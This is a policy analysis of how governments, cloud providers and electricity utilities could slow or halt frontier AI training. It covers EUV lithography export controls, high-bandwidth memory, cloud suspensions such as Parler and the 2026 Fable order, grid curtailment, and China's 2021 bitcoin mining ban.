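A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, so they can print in one exposure a pattern that takes a DUV machine several.

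Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it with mirrors in a vacuum. It makes the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. Each machine is the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and a rival would have to reproduce its supply chain as well as its designs. ASML has 5,100 suppliers and worked for almost ten years on its latest type of EUV machine. The optics come from Zeiss in Germany. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, says in *Building the Pause Button* that probably no other company could make them. It also says the best Chinese lithography machines are generations behind.

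According to PauseAI, TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. It also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. SK Hynix is the leading maker of that memory, followed by Samsung and Micron, and all three use ASML's machines too.

### Which governments could order a stop

| What they make | Company | Home government | Main legal basis |
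|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Export licences for named models |
| Advanced chips and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act, licences for strategic high-tech goods |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | Foreign Trade Act, licences for strategic items |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | United States | Export Control Reform Act |

ASML already needs permission to ship, just as the companies in the fast halts needed permission to operate. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that EUV sales had been restricted since 2019 and that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on wider limits in January 2023. The Dutch government published its rule for the more advanced DUV machines that June, effective 1 September (DutchNews.nl, *ASML facing stricter controls on exports to China from September*, 2023).

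Later changes came much faster. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reports that the Dutch government withdrew part of an existing licence. In September 2024 the government extended the licence requirement to two older models with one day's notice, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). So the Netherlands could probably stop shipments within days. But refusing a licence for shipments to Taiwan or Arizona to slow AI would be a new use of rules meant to protect security, and ASML could challenge the refusal.

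Taiwan and South Korea have similar legal powers, which they created to keep sensitive goods from weapons programmes and hostile states. Neither is known to have used them to ration sales to American buyers.

The United States claims authority over all four companies through the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML's machines depend on some American technology, so Washington could fine the company or cut it off from that technology if it disobeyed. In December 2024, the Commerce Department used the rule to block shipments of Korean-made high-bandwidth memory to China. A month earlier, Reuters reported that the department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers within days.

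Allied governments resist export controls when the cost is high. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools for China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own controls on their companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that if the bill passed, he would ask the US government not to enforce it. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said, as quoted in Stan (2026), *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

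The bill is now close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Even so, eight months of negotiation plus 150 days for the allies comes to more than a year. The bill also targets China, which both parties want to restrict, and a similar demand aimed at American developers' own suppliers would have much less support.

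### How long a cut takes to reach a data centre

Installing and testing a new EUV machine takes perhaps six months before a factory can rely on it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimates that processing an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, and packaging and testing take about six more. In its estimates of how many chips are in operation, Epoch AI allows another three to six months after a chip is sold for building the server and connecting it to a cluster.

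Adding the steps after each cut gives the time until fewer new chips start work:

| Cut | What carries on in the meantime | Time until fewer new chips start work |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Every machine already installed | 14 to 18 months |
| Servicing and spare parts | Machines until they fail, and wafers that have finished their EUV layers | 4 to 12 months after machines fail |
| Wafer output | Wafers in packaging, and chips awaiting installation | 4 to 7 months |
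| Memory shipments | The same, plus memory in stock | 4 to 7 months after stocks run out |

The row for wafer output assumes that the factory stops completely. If it finished the wafers in progress but started no new ones, the delay would be 8 to 12 months.

At current growth rates, the installed stock of chips would be a quarter smaller than expected about three and a half months after new chips stopped arriving. A complete cut in wafers or memory would therefore have this effect 8 to 11 months after the order, or later if packaging plants had memory in storage. That is slow compared with an order to stop a training run, but at least six months faster than a ban on new lithography machines.

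### Why stopping new machines does so little

Leakage would hardly be a problem for a ban on new EUV machines, because customers have no other supplier. Demand already exceeds what ASML can supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

The weakness of stopping deliveries of EUV lithography machines is that each year's machines add only modestly to those already in use. ASML had shipped more than 200 by May 2024. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for the main type at about 65 machines in 2026 and plans 30% more, or about 85, for 2027. If it shipped around 45 a year between May 2024 and the end of 2025, about 340 will be in use at the end of 2026. Stopping deliveries throughout 2027 would then leave chipmakers with 340 machines instead of 425, or 80% of the expected number. By comparison,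 stopping deliveries of AI chips for a year would leave the stock of those chips at 38% of its expected level.

A ban on new machines would reduce printing capacity somewhat more than it reduced the number of machines, because new ones are faster. ASML's current model prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. The ban would also have to cover the upgrades ASML sells for installed machines.

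Chipmakers could then maintain AI chip output by making fewer other chips. If AI chips use a third of advanced wafers, matching their share of TSMC's revenue, raising that to 42% would offset the loss of a fifth of total capacity. Chipmakers might not even need to shift wafers to AI if, as Europe 2031 projects, shortages of memory and other parts hold output well below what lithography allows.

A ban on new orders would take even longer to have an effect. Most of the orders ASML booked in the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*.

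### Spare parts and the reported kill switch

A cut in servicing would affect machines already in factories. Servicing and upgrades made up €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales between April and June 2026, which gives some idea of how much support its machines need. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in 2024 that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. They didn't say how long that would take, which would depend on how many parts customers keep. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself.

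The same Bloomberg report, which the Bangkok Post carried, cited two anonymous people who said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had said an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, but he didn't mention a remote switch.

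The report of a switch is plausible, since ASML updates the machines' software, but it describes a wartime measure to keep factories from an invader. PauseAI treats the switch as fact and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built", which the report doesn't support. In peacetime, ASML would need a legal reason to disable equipment that its customers own, and no government is known to have claimed the power to order this. Even if every machine stopped tomorrow, training would continue on the chips already in the world's data centres, and new chips would keep arriving for months.

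Requiring an export licence for parts and repairs is a more realistic way to get a similar effect. The MATCH Act originally banned servicing of restricted tools in China, including repairs, software updates and training. According to Faisal, negotiators softened the ban so that ASML would need American permission instead. Such a rule lets officials cut off one factory or a whole country without new legislation.

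### Who goes without when memory is scarce

Memory was already scarce at the start of 2026. In *Lithography systems*, an article on ASML's 2025 results, heise online expected the "memory crisis" to play a big role for ASML, whose customers include all three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

In a shortage, AI companies probably have an advantage over makers of cheap phones, because they can pay more and sign contracts further ahead. A government that cut overall memory production would therefore have to deprive other buyers of a lot of memory before frontier developers ran short.

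A ban on high-bandwidth memory alone would avoid this problem. Ordinary memory is too slow to replace it in AI training chips. South Korea could stop SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying it, but a complete cut would also require the United States to stop Micron. If Micron made a fifth of the supply and kept shipping, then a year after new chips ran short, the stock of AI chips would be about 51% of its expected size, compared with 38% under a complete cut.

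Some leakage would remain because a few companies design inference chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory. Developers could buy those to serve customers and move their better chips to training. That would take time, because the makers of the inference chips would need factory capacity too.

### What seven years of restrictions did to China

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so China is the only real test of how a chip industry fares without them. Huawei still released a phone in 2023 that rivalled the iPhone, using chips made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. PauseAI reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make AI chips on older DUV machines, but that a low share of those chips work.

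China bought much of its equipment before the rules tightened. Its chipmakers spent $38 billion on imported tools in 2024, 39% of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. ASML's sales to China rose sharply before the restrictions tightened, though heise online reports that the company attributed this to working through a backlog. China still accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025.

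Even with all that equipment, Huawei's output of computing power is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The EUV ban probably explains much of the gap, since the low output of working chips is what repeated DUV exposures tend to cause. Controls on memory and other tools also contribute, as does the lead that TSMC already had in 2019. The ban has been among the most effective controls on AI hardware, but it took years to have a significant effect.

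Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that further limits would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools sooner. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects that without imported tools they "likely won't be able to for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Both could be right, because Chinese companies could start sooner and still need many years to catch up.

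### Rare earths, China's own lever

China also holds a lever over the same supply chain because it dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, lasers and some chipmaking equipment. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

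No AI chipmaker is known to have cut output because of the controls, but they did affect AI policy. Lutnick linked the return of Nvidia's H20 sales that July to getting essential materials from China again. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, including case-by-case review of rare earths for making advanced chips, and suspended them a month later in a truce with the United States. Any government that cut off China's chip supply would have to expect similar retaliation within days, and might back down before its own measure had slowed any training.

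### Phones, cars and allied economies

If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a book by two MIRI researchers, says it "would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips" with little effect on consumer hardware. One objection is that the same factories make chips for both AI and other products. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) notes that even the DUV machines ASML sells to China can make chips for phones, electric vehicles and AI.

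The objection is strong against cutting the supply of lithography machines or spare parts, because that would reduce factories' capacity for every product. Phone makers would probably run short of chips before AI developers, who can outbid them.

The concern about harm to consumer electronics is much weaker for a stop to AI chips or their memory. TSMC could use the freed wafers for phone and laptop processors. According to Micron, high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of data. Ending its production would therefore make ordinary memory more plentiful. Switching production lines would take some months, but phones would probably end up cheaper.

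The harm to allied economies is harder to avoid. A third of TSMC's 2025 revenue of about $120 billion is $40 billion a year, over four times what the MATCH Act puts at risk for ASML. SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their most profitable memory business. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production caps and export controls as parts of a worldwide pause, without assuming that the political will exists. Taiwan and South Korea would each want compensation, or an assurance that the other wouldn't take the orders it gave up. Negotiating either could easily take longer than the four to seven months a cut would take to reach the data centres.

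## Cloud providers and data centre owners

A cut in the supply of wafers or memory takes at least four months to reach data centres, and a training run can finish in that time. A cloud company could stop a run the same day, because it controls the chips the run is using. But this lever exists only where one company trains the model and another owns the machines.

### Who trains on whose machines

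| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Who owns the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly SpaceX |

The figures are Epoch AI's central estimates, and some are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Ownership is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and those two developers account for about 48% of the table's total. For most of the rest, no outside provider could refuse service. Google, for example, would be pausing its own development if it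 withheld chips from Google DeepMind.

The arrangements became more complicated in 2026. SpaceX now rents chips to both Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI laboratory. Anthropic has also added suppliers. Forkast counted seven arrangements in August, including one with the chip designer AMD for two gigawatts of capacity, starting in the first half of 2027. Having more suppliers reduces how much any one of them can slow a developer by withholding capacity.

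Less is public about the Chinese developers. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, and ByteDance can both train on their own machines. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had built its own clusters. Moonshot, a smaller developer, received part of an investment from Alibaba as cloud credit. The most exposed Chinese training is probably what Alibaba and ByteDance do in Southeast Asia on American chips rented from separate companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia.

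Some developers own their chips but lease the building. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for example, belongs mostly to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. A building's owner has much less power than a cloud company because it doesn't administer the computers. The owner would generally need a breach of the lease and a court order to evict a tenant that pays its rent.

### What a provider can switch off

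A cloud customer reaches its chips through accounts that the provider administers. To suspend the customer, the provider disables the login credentials, stops the machines or blocks network traffic to them. This can be done remotely and takes minutes to hours. A large training run stops almost immediately, because its chips have to exchange results after every step.

The developer would lose little finished work if it could still reach its files. A saved copy from which training can resume typically takes 14 bytes per parameter, so a copy of a two-trillion-parameter model would take up 28 terabytes and cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 40 minutes. But the copy is often in the provider's own storage. To end the run for good, the provider would have to withhold the files as well as the chips, which is harder to defend because the files belong to the developer.

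Replacing the chips would be much harder. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so losing half of it would have set the company back about six months. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and products, so it could have protected its research by closing its products, but few companies would choose to. A company would more likely run fewer experiments, limit customers' use and pay other cloud companies well above the usual price.

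The other difficulty is that a cloud company has paid for its chips and will want to rent them to someone else after a customer leaves, possibly to another frontier developer. If SpaceX took its chips back from Anthropic and used them to train Grok, Anthropic would slow down and SpaceX would speed up. A suspension slows the field as a whole only if the cloud company keeps the chips idle or restricts what the next customer does with them.

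### What the contracts allow

Cloud companies' standard terms favour the provider. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also end the agreement without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice. The agreement generally caps damages at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. But a developer that commits to spending tens of billions of dollars will have negotiated its own terms, and most of those contracts are private.

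The main exception is SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, because SpaceX had to describe it to investors before going public. According to that description, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agreement runs through May 2029, but either company may end it on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described it as a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period, according to Gizmodo. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reported that an amended prospectus gave the initial term as three months. By all of these accounts, the initial term is over. If the terms haven't changed, notice given on 5 December 2026 would let SpaceX take the chips back on 5 March 2027.

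Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute itself. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if that happened, according to Parameter. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to run Claude for subscribers. Losing it would therefore hurt Anthropic's customers first, and would hurt training only if the company moved chips from research to replace the lost capacity.

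Musk also wrote in May that SpaceX had the right to take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. If the clause exists, it would mainly let SpaceX leave sooner, because SpaceX can already leave after 90 days without proving anything. A court would have to decide what counts as harming humanity, and whether SpaceX, a competitor of Anthropic's, was invoking the clause in good faith.

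Other cloud providers have a strong financial reason to keep serving the AI developers that use their data centres. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic has committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). If Amazon stopped Anthropic's training, it would damage its investment and lose one of its largest customers. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake.

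### Parler, Nayara and the Israeli military

Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, is the best-known case of a cloud company dropping a customer. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight the next day. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and concluded that Parler couldn't moderate its site adequately. It offered to preserve Parler's data so that the site could move elsewhere.

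Parler sued on 11 January, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the account. She found that the contract allowed Amazon to suspend or terminate an account immediately when a customer broke the rules, and Parler hadn't denied breaking them. Parler returned on 15 February with a much smaller hosting company, after five weeks offline.

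Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, got its services back much sooner. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns 49% of Nayara, which the European Union sanctioned on 18 July 2025. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services four days later, although India doesn't recognise the EU's sanctions. Nayara petitioned the High Court in Delhi, saying that it had paid for the services in full and couldn't reach its own data. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, but Nayara had meanwhile moved its email to an Indian company.

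Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened an inquiry and on 25 September, 50 days after the report, disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services for breaking the company's ban on mass surveillance. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content. The unit had reportedly moved the data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, within days of the first report.

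In each case the provider could act quickly once it had decided to, and no court stopped it beforehand. The customers recovered because email and storage are easy to find elsewhere, and even Parler needed only a modest number of servers. A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips with fast connections between them. It could move its model as easily as Unit 8200 moved its recordings, but it might wait months for somewhere to continue training.

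### Amazon's part in the June order

In June 2026 Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud providers, had a safety complaint about its customer. Amazon's researchers had found the Fable jailbreak that led to the Commerce Department's order. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The department issued the order on Friday afternoon.

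Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Amazon didn't confirm the conversations. A spokesperson told Reuters that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

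The cloud companies' notices show that they were carrying out Anthropic's decision. Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon posted a notice 36 minutes later, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), saying that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Vercel (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*) and Microsoft-owned GitHub (2026), which both resell access to models, also withdrew Fable.

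Removing two models from the largest cloud took about four hours from the government's letter. Restoring them was just as simple, and Amazon's customers could use Fable again within a day of the controls ending, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

These companies were acting as sellers of finished models. None of their notices mentioned the chips Anthropic trains on, and there is no sign that Amazon restricted access to them. Amazon could probably have stopped selling Fable on its own authority, but it isn't known to have done so before Anthropic asked.

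No cloud provider is publicly known to have refused on safety grounds to supply compute for training. A private refusal could have gone unnoticed, since neither side would have much reason to announce it. But Amazon's conduct in June suggests that providers would rather leave such decisions to the government. Amazon had evidence of a danger, the technical means to stop its tenant and probably some contractual grounds for doing so, but it made a phone call rather than stop the tenant itself.

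That was a reasonable choice for Amazon. If Amazon alone had cut off Anthropic's training, it would have faced a lawsuit and pushed Anthropic towards Google and Microsoft. Agreeing with those competitors to cut off the training together would have been more effective, but American antitrust law treats many such agreements as illegal group boycotts.

### What the law could require of providers

A government order would remove some of these obstacles. Under the Defense Production Act, a company isn't liable for damages that result from complying with an order, so a cloud provider told to reassign its chips wouldn't have to compensate the customer for breaking their contract. There would still be doubts about whether the Act can be used just to stop training. If a judge ordered a developer to halt a training run, a cloud provider that knew of the injunction and helped the developer defy it could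 also be in contempt of court.

Most proposals written for cloud companies are about foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could have restricted or banned certain accounts. No final version is known to have taken effect. The rule would not have affected OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are American companies whose cloud providers already know who they are.

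The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still before Congress on 30 July. The Senate still hadn't passed it in November.

The bill would settle whether export controls cover rented computing power. Cloud companies have assumed for nearly twenty years that renting it out isn't an export, Crowell & Moring (2026) note. The bill's Senate sponsors read current law the same way, saying in a statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) that the Bureau of Industry and Security "has no authority to require a license" for training on American chips through the cloud. Under the House text, the government could require one if the use of a chip "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy,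 according to Baker McKenzie.

The bill is aimed at China, but its wording might also affect American developers. According to the congressional summary that CongressDocket reproduces, remote access includes any access by a foreign person, over a network, from a different location than the item. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco who logs in to a cluster in Indiana seems to qualify. Commerce could then require a licence for foreign employees to use the chips, in addition to its existing power over the technology they see. The developer could still continue the run with citizens and permanent residents, as it could under the existing power.

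SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, is the closest any legislature has come to requiring operators of computing clusters to be able to stop training. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a model the bill covered, and assess whether they intended to do so. They would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the computing resources those customers were using to train or run models. The bill didn't specify when operators should use that ability. A legislature reviving the idea would have to name an official who can order a shutdown, and extend the requirement to companies like Google that train on their own machines.

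## Electricity supply and permits

A utility could stop a training run by opening a circuit breaker, though batteries and backup generators would delay the effect. Cutting off a running site takes minutes to hours and affects chips already installed. Governments and utilities also decide whether a new data centre may be built and when it gets power. Refusing a new connection affects clusters that may be a year or more from opening.

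### Who can cut power to a running site

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from second to second. When supply runs short, the grid operator first gets large users to cut their consumption temporarily, which is called curtailment. If that isn't enough, it orders local utilities to disconnect customers.

Cutting off several large sites at once would be risky for the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power. The sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, and grid operators had to lower it. An official who wanted to shut down several gigawatt-sized campuses would probably have to do it in stages over some hours.

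Texas's Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, sets unusually explicit rules for sites that can draw 75 megawatts or more. Sites connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency cuts. ERCOT can also require large sites to switch to backup generators or reduce their use before it cuts off other customers. These powers apply only in a grid emergency. The worst recent emergency was in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power plants and ERCOT ordered up to 20,000 megawatts of cuts over about three days.

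PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois and for Washington, DC, expects a power shortage and tried to make new data centres the first to have their supply cut. Its auction for supply in 2028/29 ended 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would have applied to new sites of 50 megawatts or more that didn't bring enough generation of their own.

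The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026. *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) explains that data centres mostly buy their power at retail, and that federal law leaves retail sales to the states. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. As a last resort, PJM can still order a "manual load dump", in which utilities disconnect customers, but it can't have them disconnect data centres first.

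Some data centres will accept earlier cuts to their power in exchange for an earlier connection. FERC (2026) describes an interim service for sites beside power plants, available until the necessary grid upgrades are complete. Customers who take it agree to have their power curtailed before a system emergency begins, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

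### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

The strongest federal power over the grid is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the Energy Secretary can use within hours. The section, published in govinfo's *Title 16—Conservation*, applies during a war or in an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The secretary can issue an order without notice or a hearing. The Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority* notes that no one has to apply for the order first.

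Someone who wanted to use the section against a training run would first argue that a dangerous AI model falls under "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* supports a broad reading, since it finds that the department can order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

However, the section lets the secretary require temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". It doesn't mention cutting off a customer. The department's rules, in the eCFR, describe the authority as a way to order connections and deliveries that relieve an emergency. A court would probably read "other causes" alongside the shortages listed before it and conclude that the emergency has to concern electricity. In a real shortage, the secretary could order a utility to send electricity elsewhere, which might leave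 a data centre without enough. An order to cut off one data centre while electricity was plentiful would be very hard to defend.

The department has used the section to add supply. Since May 2025 it has kept several old power plants open past their planned closing dates. During a winter storm in January 2026 it let grid operators in Texas and PJM call on backup generators at data centres, which freed power for other customers without shutting down the computers.

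None of these rules lets an official cut off a data centre because of what it is computing. Utilities can disconnect customers who don't pay or whose equipment is unsafe, but otherwise they generally have to serve them. A state legislature could add another ground for disconnection. FERC's October ruling may help such a law, because it confirms that states regulate retail service. A developer would argue, however, that federal law prevents a state from using electricity supply to regulate AI.

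### What curtailment does to a training run

Suppose a site loses *h* hours of power a year, spread evenly over the 8,760 hours in the year. A run that would normally take *T* days then takes *T* / (1 − *h*/8,760) days. Here is the result for a run of Grok 4's size, which would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s:

| Hours lost per year | Share of the year | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.25% | 145.4 days |
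| 88 | 1% | 146.5 days |
| 438 | 5% | 153 days |
| 1,752 | 20% | 181 days |
| 4,380 | 50% | 290 days |

Restarting after each cut adds a little time. If the 88 hours came in 35 cuts of two and a half hours, and reloading the saved model and repeating lost work took another hour each time, the run would take 147 days. If all 35 cuts fell during the run, it would take 150 days. A three-day blackout like the one in Texas would add about three days.

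A grid operator would have to cut power for nearly five hours a day, all year, to lengthen the training run by a quarter. No reliability rule provides for cuts anywhere near that long. The developer might also reduce the delay by lowering the power to its chips instead of switching them off, because chips often slow by a smaller percentage than the reduction in power.

Curtailment rules may speed up AI development. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption at peak times. Curtailment at that rate would delay a training run of Grok 4's size by about nine hours, which a developer would accept to get its next campus connected a year sooner.

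### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has shown with bitcoin mining that a state can shut down large-scale computing for reasons other than grid reliability. Miners earn new bitcoin by using specialised chips to guess an answer to a mathematical puzzle before anyone else does. In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

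Inner Mongolia acted first, because it was missing its energy-saving targets. In February 2021 it proposed to close all its bitcoin mines by the end of April. On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, citing financial risk. Its statement contained no detailed rules, but provincial governments responded within weeks. On 9 June a prefecture in Xinjiang ordered mines in a large industrial park to stop the same day, and Qinghai also ordered mines to close. On 18 June Sichuan told electricity companies to stop supplying 26 mining projects by 20 June. Many miners had expected Sichuan to spare them because they used its surplus hydropower.

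Bitcoin's records show how quickly these orders worked. The network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks of transactions, or roughly every two weeks, to keep blocks arriving about ten minutes apart. Each adjustment therefore reflects the average computing power since the last one. The figures below are calculated from those adjustments and given in exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second.

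| Period in 2021 | Average computing power | Main government action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 May | 179 | Inner Mongolia's deadline had just passed |
| 13–29 May | 151 | State Council committee calls for a crackdown |
| 30 May–13 June | 143 | Xinjiang and Qinghai order closures |
| 14 June–3 July | 103 | Sichuan cuts off electricity |
| 3–17 July | 98 | None |
| 18–31 July | 104 | None |

The network lost about 45% of its computing power in two months, almost exactly China's share before the ban. Measured weekly, computing power reached its low at the start of July, six weeks after the State Council committee's statement, at about half the May peak. The steepest fall came after Sichuan's order, which went to the electricity companies as well as the miners.

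The formal national rule came on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and ten other bodies published a notice that banned new mining projects and required existing ones to close over time. The notice also added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to remaining miners' electricity price and forbade mining in facilities presented as data centres.

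Many bitcoin mining machines left China. According to the Cambridge centre's figures, the American share of mining rose from 17% to 35% between April and August 2021, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%. Part of that increase came from the smaller world total, but computing power still rose by more than half in both countries. The new mines strained Kazakhstan's grid so badly that its operator cut them off in January 2022.

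Some mining also continued in China. The Cambridge centre's estimate of China's share of mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. The centre locates miners by their internet addresses, so miners were probably hiding their locations in July and August. If the September figure is right, Chinese mining was still down by nearly two thirds from its level before the ban.

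The worldwide total had recovered to 173 exahashes per second by early December and passed its May level in January 2022. Relocation accounts for only part of the recovery, because a high bitcoin price and deliveries of new machines also helped.

AI developers would find it harder to move than miners did. A mining machine needs only cheap power and an ordinary internet connection, and many can run in a shipping container. A large training cluster needs fast links between its chips, heavy cooling and usually a building designed for it. Moving one would probably take many months even if a suitable building were available. If one country banned training, the work might therefore move abroad more slowly than mining did after China's ban, unless developers could rent chips already running in other countries.

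The legal process is harder to copy. Provincial governments in China closed mines in response to a political signal, four months before the detailed national rule appeared, and no court delayed them. An American governor would need a statute before doing the same, and could expect opponents to request an injunction that day.

### New grid connections

In the United States, a developer that wants grid power for a new campus usually applies to the local utility. A state utility commission approves the utility's prices and terms, and FERC oversees the interstate network. Any of these three bodies can slow a project by asking for studies, financial guarantees or grid upgrades.

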